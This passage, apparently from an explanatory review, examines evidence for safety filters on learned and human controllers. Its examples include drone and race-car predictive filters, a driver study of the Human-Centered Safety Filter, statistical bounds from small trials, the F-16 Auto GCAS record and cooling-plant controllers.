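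Suppose the filter can either pass the current proposal and correct the next one by 1, or correct both by 0.5. A one-step filter compares a penalty of 0 with a penalty of 0.25, so it passes the current proposal. A two-step filter compares 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 with 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.46, so it starts correcting immediately. Both filters have the same safety constraints and the same proof of recursive feasibility.

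The hardware test, also an early one, used a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. A conventional controller tried to fly it back and forth along a line, up to 1.5 m from the centre, although the limits were 0.75 m from the centre and a speed of 0.5 m/s. The filter used a linear model of position and velocity, fitted to earlier flights. It ran at 25 steps per second and planned ten steps ahead. Each version of the filter had five flights of about 20 seconds. The drone's input is a target position, so the table gives the filter's corrections in metres.

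| Average per flight | No filter | One-step filter | One-step filter with a penalty on input changes | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the input (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Overall size of corrections (m) | – | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Share of steps corrected | – | 15% | 60% | 35% | 39% |

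Without a filter, the controller broke both limits. With the one-step filter, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 cm on average near the position limit. The ten-step filter, which counts corrections over ten steps, reduced this by 78%, to 3.6 cm. It intervened about two and a half times as often as the one-step filter, but more gently.

The penalty on input changes, which Tearle's group used for the race car, discourages every rapid change, including safe ones. In a simulation where the controller followed a fast but safe path, the filter with this penalty pulled the machine well off course, while the one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene.

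The ten-step version took about 60% longer to solve in simulation. It also needs a controller that it can query about future states, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues consider their simulation approach unsuitable for a human operator.

The filtered drone did not come close to the position limit, partly because the filter left a large margin for model error. The group set this margin from the largest error in its identification flights. This is a reasonable estimate but not a proven bound, because a worn propeller or a draught could produce a larger error.

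### Wind and tyre grip

A margin that covers every possible wind or road surface would make a filter very cautious. Some recent filters instead adjust their model to the conditions.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) tests a safety filter on a Crazyflie 2.1 drone. The filter considers 250,000 combinations of sideways forces and infers which are acting on the drone from a look-back window of three steps. A conventional controller running at 50 Hz proposed accelerations, and the filter had to keep the drone away from a cylindrical obstacle. In one test, a fan blew the hovering drone towards the obstacle. In another, the drone carried a swinging weight, so the force on it kept changing. The filter kept the drone safe with the swinging weight, and the experimenters then cut the rope in flight to change the dynamics abruptly. The filter can infer only disturbances that its model can represent, here constant or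 changing horizontal forces, so these tests do not show whether it could handle a failing motor.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a full-size car near the limit of its tyres' grip. Their model has eight state variables, too many to compute reachability on a grid, so a neural network approximates the safety value. The network's inputs include the shape of the track ahead and the assumed friction between tyres and road, so an engineer can enter a lower friction value for a slippery surface without retraining it. At each step, the filter compares 129 possible commands and, from those that satisfy a barrier condition, chooses the one closest to the proposed command.

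A professional driver, told to approach the boundary, tested the filter on a skidpad, a paved area for handling tests. An autonomous racing controller then drove with the same kind of filter. The car stayed in its corridor in every session, with accelerations of up to 0.99 g, excluding the highest 1%. The racing controller's lap time varied by only 3.1% across three learned safety functions.

The safety margin measures the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the corridor's edge, so part of the body could cross the edge while the car still counts as "in its corridor". Sahin and colleagues also treat the learned safety value as uncertified. If the friction value entered is too high, the filter can classify an unrecoverable state as safe, as in the earlier example with weak brakes.

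*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* reports that its learned filter takes only about 3 ms per step in a shared-control racing application. The filter has to keep the car within 3 m of the centre line of an oval course with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius.

### Legged robots

On a walking robot, a delay in the filter can cause a fall. *Shield-Loco* (2026) avoids this by separating balance from planning. The predictive filter changes only where a four-legged Unitree Go2 should place its feet, while a learned policy follows these targets at 50 Hz and keeps the robot stable if the filter is slow. The filter runs on an external computer, which sends the targets through a cable. In the experiments, it moved planned footsteps off objects and steered the robot around a box and several poles. It intervened less aggressively with a horizon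 of eight steps than with a shorter one. All hardware runs succeeded, but the robot still depended on the cable and external computer.

*FAITH* (2026) addresses the case where no safe action is left, which most safety proofs exclude. A person pushes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot near boxes that it must not hit. After a light push, the robot recovers its balance and avoids the boxes. If it can no longer stay upright, the learned filter looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, which can mean falling away from the boxes. The filter uses the robot's state and laser scans of its surroundings to set joint targets 50 times per second, although new scans arrive only ten times per second. The paper presents these tests as qualitative demonstrations, without statistics on safety or harm, and does not quantify the effects of sensor noise or delays.

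### Filters that fail and filters removed after training

In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), a seven-joint robot arm carried 6.8 kg of weights towards a goal near an obstacle. An ordinary predictive controller was safe in 30% of hardware runs, and a safety-filter baseline was safe in 40%. The paper's method was safe in 80%. It included the safety value in the controller's planning instead of correcting its actions afterwards. These results support planning for safety and performance together, but the experimenters slowed the arm down to protect people and equipment, so the rates might differ at higher speeds.

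The simulation studies did not settle whether a policy trained under a filter could later operate without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports 18 flights of three or five Crazyflie drones without a filter. No propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle's rim, but two drones touched in a tight layout. They touched because the policy had given them converging target positions, not because of poor tracking. This is a reason to keep the filter running, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends, at least when machines share a narrow space.

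The clearance from the obstacles also depended on a generous buffer. The policy treated each obstacle as having a radius of 0.30 m, although the real radius was 0.16 m. In four of the flights, a drone entered this buffer without hitting the obstacle.

### The Human-Centered Safety Filter

A filter that supervises a person has to prevent accidents without making the person feel that they have lost control. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) studied this with 83 people who used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator.

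Their Human-Centered Safety Filter uses a neural network to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin that will occur if the driver takes action u in state x and the safest possible actions follow. The margin is the distance to the track edge or the nearest car, whichever is smaller. V(x) is the highest Q available in that state. The filter chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

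Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 · V(x)

The filter's barrier condition lets V fall by up to 30% per step. This leaves the driver a lot of freedom, because the filter runs 30 times per second and V could fall by 97% in ten steps, or a third of a second. Arrows on the screen show how the filter is changing the driver's steering, throttle and braking.

The comparison filter, a last-resort filter, does not intervene until V reaches zero, then hands control to a fallback policy. Both filters estimated danger with the same network, so the study compared two ways of intervening. Training took more than three weeks. It needed no equations of motion because the network learned from driving in the simulator.

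The final version of the filter considers only 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback's action. Oh and colleagues also tried searching all possible actions, but safety was unsatisfactory, which they attribute to errors in the network. This failure is probably another case of model exploitation.

Each participant drove for five minutes without a filter, then ten minutes under the assigned condition, then five more without a filter. In the middle session, 29 people had the Human-Centered Safety Filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All were told they might receive assistance, so that believing they had help would affect the groups equally.

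The Human-Centered Safety Filter kept failures close to zero. Drivers using it left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall. They also had fewer collisions than either of the other groups, but these differences were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that training did not treat the other car as an adversary. Otherwise, the filter would have needed to prevent overtaking, because a hostile driver can cause a collision whenever two cars are side by side.

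The new filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers using the new filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those using the last-resort filter. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. People seem to mind frequent small corrections less than less frequent, larger ones, at least over ten minutes.

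Drivers without a filter reported the strongest sense of control, though not significantly stronger than drivers with the new filter. Oh's group concludes that the filter does not compromise the driver's agency. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the new filter beats the last-resort filter. With groups of 29 and 25 people, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss in the sense of control. The same caution applies to the collision results.

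*AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, D'Oleire Uquillas's summary for general readers, lists predictability among the ratings that tended to favour the new filter. That rating deserves little weight because answers to the two opposite questions meant to measure it agreed poorly, with a consistency score of 0.175 where 0.70 is the usual minimum.

Drivers may also have begun to rely on the filters. When the filters were switched off for the last session, both assisted groups' lap times became slower, while the unassisted group's continued to improve, although the differences were not significant. The study could not test how drivers behave after months of assistance, or when a mistake could injure them.

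### What a few successful trials can show

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports one of the few hardware tests with a clear success count for each method. A small delivery robot drove at constant speed through ten random arrangements of obstacles. Its onboard filter combined a simple steering-only vehicle model with a safety function learned from synthetic warehouse data. The robot completed all ten runs with either of two versions of the filter, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter.

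If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For ten successful runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 30% by the approximation 3/n and 26% by the exact equation. A filter that fails in a quarter of all runs could therefore have succeeded in all ten.

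The comparison with the unfiltered planner is also uncertain. If both methods were equally reliable, all three failures among the 20 runs would still occur with the unfiltered planner about 10% of the time. The two methods also used different planners, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

For continuous driving, the same rule applies to time. The 29 people with the Human-Centered Safety Filter drove for a total of 290 minutes in the middle session. Even if none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/290 per minute, or about one failure every 97 minutes. That rate would be good for amateurs racing at Silverstone but terrible for a car on public roads.

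The bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. All five flights of each quadrotor filter started at the same point and followed the same path, so they mostly measured repeatability. Experimenters also chose the hazards in advance and built them into the filter's constraints. A professional driver trying to leave a marked corridor is a demanding test, but only of the corridor constraint.

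Many of the laboratory tests also relied on motion capture, which gives the filter much better information than most machines have in practice. Some latent-space filters for robot arms, including the one in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), instead work from camera images. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a quadrotor that flew outdoors through dense vegetation using a depth camera and a filter on its learned policy. Its hardware could not reach the highest speeds from the simulation, so the fastest manoeuvres, which leave the least time to correct an error, remain untested on the real drone.

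## Evidence from systems in use

Few of the robot and vehicle trials ran for more than a few hours in total. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls fighter jets out of dives, has been in service with the US Air Force since late 2014 and runs on more than 600 F-16s. Its record is far longer than any experimental filter's, but it supervises human pilots, so the record is evidence about the filter principle and only indirectly about learned controllers.

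### A filter for fighter pilots

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page on the ground-collision avoidance system. The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, become too absorbed in a task, or lost track of which way is up.

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, describes how the system works:

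1. It predicts the jet's trajectory from its GPS position and altitude, and compares the trajectory with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, with the wings producing five times the lift of level flight.
4. Once the jet is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override the system at any time. Of the filters described earlier, the system is most similar to model predictive shielding, which also checks a single fixed fallback instead of searching for a plan. As in Simplex, the fallback fully replaces the pilot's commands instead of blending with them.

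In one case, a student fainted during a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor repeatedly radioed "recover" but got no answer. The jet would have hit the ground within about four seconds, but it rolled upright and climbed. The instructor didn't know that the system had started the recovery until watching the cockpit video after the flight.

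### How late is late enough

A filter that waits until the last moment has to know how much height its fallback needs. For a jet that dives at angle θ with constant speed v and pulls up with n times its normal lift, the flight path turns upwards at a rate of g(n − cos θ)/v. Adding up the height lost until the jet is level gives

height lost = (v²/g) · ln( (n − cos θ) / (n − 1) )

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a case that can be used to check the formula. In March 2021, an F-22 pilot looking for another aircraft flew into a 42° dive over the Pacific at about 800 mph. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, losing 2,790 feet in the recovery. With n = 5, the formula gives about 2,660 feet, which is close given that it ignores the roll and any change of speed and uses the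 5 g value from the F-16.

The jet was losing about 785 feet per second. If the system had waited another 2.2 seconds in the same dive, the same pull-up would have ended in the sea. The height needed to pull up grows with the square of the speed, so a jet at 400 mph would have needed only a quarter as much. A system that triggered at a single fixed altitude would therefore act too late in fast dives or much too early in slow ones.

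The F-16 and F-35 versions automatically adjust the recovery altitude to the terrain below. The F-22's version uses a minimum altitude that the pilot enters, which the Air Force Safety Center describes as "an artificial floor". A fixed floor works well over water, but in mountains it protects the jet only if the pilot has set it above the peaks.

### Permission to fly low

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which rules out any manoeuvre beyond the limits of the aircraft or its pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level flight, weapons use, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

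A predictive safety filter has the opposite order of priorities. Its constraints are absolute, and it stays as close to the proposed action as they allow. The Air Force's order of priorities leaves the designer less room for error margins. If a mission requires flying 500 feet above the ground, a filter with a 600-foot margin for map errors is useless, however many crashes it would prevent. The designer has to accept a smaller margin and, with it, a few crashes that a more cautious system would have prevented.

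This seems right for a filter that people can override, but it means that the requirements themselves allow some failures. A pilot whose jet pulls up during normal low flying has a good reason to override the system, and it then protects nobody. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths.

Before the system entered service, the laboratory tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups, none of which failed. If the pull-ups were independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.18%. But each flight contained 16 pull-ups on average, all with the same aircraft, map and software. If a fault would affect a whole flight, n should be the number of flights, which raises the bound to 2.9%. Both bounds cover only pull-ups that the system started, so they exclude any dive it failed to recognise.

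### Who counts as saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier notice, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, figures that the head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The counts may differ only because they were made on different dates.

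For the F-22, the two organisations that Popular Science asked disagree about what a save is.

| F-22 incident | What the system did | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | Sounded a warning at 1,540 feet, after which the pilot recovered | Save | Not counted |
| Alaska, June 2020 | Pulled the jet out of an inverted dive at about 600 mph | Save | Save |
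| Pacific, March 2021 | Pulled the jet out of the 42° dive | Save | Not counted |

In the 2016 incident, the jet was descending at 9,400 feet per minute, so it would have reached the water almost ten seconds after the warning. The Safety Center counted a save because the disoriented pilot would probably have either hit the water or gone below the 1,000-foot floor, which is not in itself a crash.

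The 2021 case is harder to judge because, although the system took over, the pilot was conscious and might have looked up in the remaining 2.2 seconds. Lockheed Martin says that its figure follows an internal analysis by another safety office in the Department of Defense, and that the company lacked the data for its usual analysis of F-22 incidents. Nobody can rerun the dive without the system, so every count of saves depends on a judgement about what the pilot would have done.

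That judgement may be generous. Based on historical accident rates, the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. The number of pilots counted as saved has already passed ten, and the jets are still flying. Perhaps the forecast was too low, or pilots have had more such emergencies than before. Some of those pilots may also have recovered without the system.

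### A power failure that took the filter too

The clearest recorded failure happened in South Korea in May 2023, when an F-16 flying in cloud partially lost electrical power eleven seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), within 30 seconds the jet lost its inertial navigation, the horizon lines on the pilot's main display, all outside communication and Auto GCAS.

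According to Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Osan Air Base F-16C mishap*, the aircraft's instruments showed a false horizon with no failure indications. The pilot noticed that the readings were inaccurate and tried the standby instrument, which gave a different reading from the main one. He came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and ejected 710 feet above the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the flight lasted two minutes and 41 seconds and the loss was $29.4 million.

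Auto GCAS exists to prevent this kind of accident, in which a disoriented pilot is flying a descending aircraft. A filter helps most if it fails independently of the controller it supervises. Suppose a pilot becomes dangerously disoriented on one flight in 100,000, and the filter is not working on one flight in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on one flight in 100 million. But if a power fault causes both on one flight in a million, they coincide about a hundred times as often, and making the filter's software more reliable would barely reduce that rate.

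For learned control, the shared part is often a sensor, such as the thermometer in the earlier example that reads 2 °C too low.

The accident board attributed the crash to the power disruption and the weather, and the magazine treats the loss of Auto GCAS as one of their effects. A count of the system's saves would not include this crash.

### Missing denominators

The Air Force nearly abandoned Auto GCAS because of a flawed accident study. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme after the study examined disoriented pilots flying into terrain. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the study "did not have denominators", meaning that it counted accidents without the flying hours in which they had occurred. With the hours included, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from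 pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, and that Auto GCAS alone addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighters.

The counts of saves also lack a denominator, but they can be roughly checked. Air Force Times' *Guardsman killed in F-16C crash became disoriented, distracted, safety report says* (2021) reports at least 130 deaths in F-16 accidents since 1975, or almost three a year. If three quarters of those deaths came from flying into the ground, and two thirds of today's F-16s have the system, we would expect it to save about 1.4 pilots a year. By 2022, Lockheed Martin credited it with saving 11 F-16 pilots in under eight years, also about 1.4 a year.

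The match is closer than such rough inputs can justify. The fleet flew a different number of hours in 1990 than in 2020, some of the dead may not have been pilots, and training and displays have changed. Still, the match suggests that the number of claimed saves has the right order of magnitude.

A stronger test would compare deaths per flying hour in jets with and without the system. The remaining third of the F-16s could serve as an imperfect comparison group. The Air Force equipped the Block 40 and 50 models before starting on the older Block 30 jets of the Air National Guard, so the groups differ in equipment and probably in pilots and missions.

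Such a comparison could show that the system works, but not much about how well it works. If 1.4 pilots a year would otherwise die in the equipped jets, ten years without such a death would be overwhelming evidence of some benefit. But a system that prevented only 90% of these deaths would still have about a 25% chance of going ten years without one. Even if the laboratory's figure of 98% is right, the fleet would need several more decades to confirm it.

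The comparison also depends on which crashes it includes. In the 2021 Air Force Times report, an F-16 pilot lost his bearings at night after a GPS fault, and his jet hit a forest in Michigan at over 600 knots. The article does not mention Auto GCAS. Depending on whether the jet had the system, the crash is either another failure or an argument for installing it. If the jet had it, the GPS fault that distracted the pilot may also have deprived the filter of position data. Computing the filter's failure rate requires knowing its state in every accident.

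### What gets reported

The Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin publish counts of saves but not of false activations, although avoiding false activations ranks above preventing collisions in the requirements. Organisations have more reason to publicise a rescued pilot than an unnecessary pull-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentions that the squadron that tested the system "still tests fixes to issues found in the field", but doesn't describe the issues. They may be trivial, but details of them would be more useful than another rescue story for estimating how often the filter errs.

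The system is also changing. In captions from May 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes it as "actively being expanded and upgraded". An upgrade may well make it safer, but flights with the old software provide little evidence about faults that the new software introduces. Researchers who retrain a learned filter face the same problem more often.

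### From pilots to learned policies

Auto GCAS, a safety filter with a simple fallback, has supervised fighter pilots for years without a model of how they fly. This supports one of the main claims for safety filters, that they require a model of the machine but not of the policy, even when the policy is complicated.

The record also transfers less well because learned policies can need the filter far more often than pilots do. Pilots are trained to avoid the ground and seldom need the system. Policies that learned under a filter can depend on it constantly, like the drone policies whose actions UPSi still changed more than 80% of the time. A failure rate that is excellent for an occasional backup can therefore be unacceptable for a filter in constant use. If a filter fails in one of every 560 interventions, the upper bound from the Air Force's tests, the expected number of failures is 0.02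 over 12 genuine emergencies and 1.8 over 1,000 rescues.

### Learned control of cooling plants

Cooling plants are a closer example of a learned controller in a real installation. In the live experiments by Luo and colleagues, described at the beginning, the reported savings were about 9% and 13%.

The owner of a cooling plant can switch between the old and new controllers every few days and compare their energy use under similar weather, which is not possible with a fighter fleet. Comparing this year's electricity bill with last year's does not separate the controller's effect from that of a mild summer. If daily energy use still varies by 15% after correction for weather and occupancy, the owner needs about 44 days with each controller for an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 9%, or 21 days each for a saving of 13%. The first hours after each switch should not count, because the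 walls still hold heat or cold from the previous controller.

The same 44 days are far too short to establish safety. If no room overheats in that time, the daily risk could still be almost 7%. The new policy in the first section's invented example, which overheats a room one day in 50, would have a 41% chance of running for 44 days without overheating one. So an owner will usually know that a learned controller saves money long before knowing whether it is safe.

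Leaving out the periods when the old rules take back control can also overstate the savings. If the learned controller saves 12% while it runs, but the old rules are in charge for a fifth of the plant's energy use, the plant saves 9.6% overall. Handovers are most likely in unusual conditions, so leaving them out also removes the hours that are most useful for finding the policy's limits.

### Releasing a new policy in stages

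SPI methods use old records to decide whether to replace the baseline, and even HCPI's marketing test used a simulator instead of live visitors. An owner with several plants could also test the new policy in operation by releasing it in stages. A few plants would get it first, while the others kept the baseline as a control group. A rule would return the first plants to the baseline if something went wrong.

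Suppose an owner tries the new policy from the invented example in two buildings for 30 days, and returns both to the baseline if any room overheats. If the 60 building-days are independent, the owner would reject the new policy about 70% of the time, and would reject a policy as safe as the baseline about 6% of the time. Extending the trial to 150 building-days would raise the chance of rejecting the new policy to 95% and the chance of a false alarm to 14%.

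The calculation assumes that buildings fail independently, which is doubtful for overheating because buildings in the same city share heat waves. A trial in a cool month could pass any number of buildings without testing the policy in hot weather. An automatic return to the baseline that triggers only after a room has overheated limits repeat overheating but does not prevent the first occurrence, so a staged release still needs a filter in each building.
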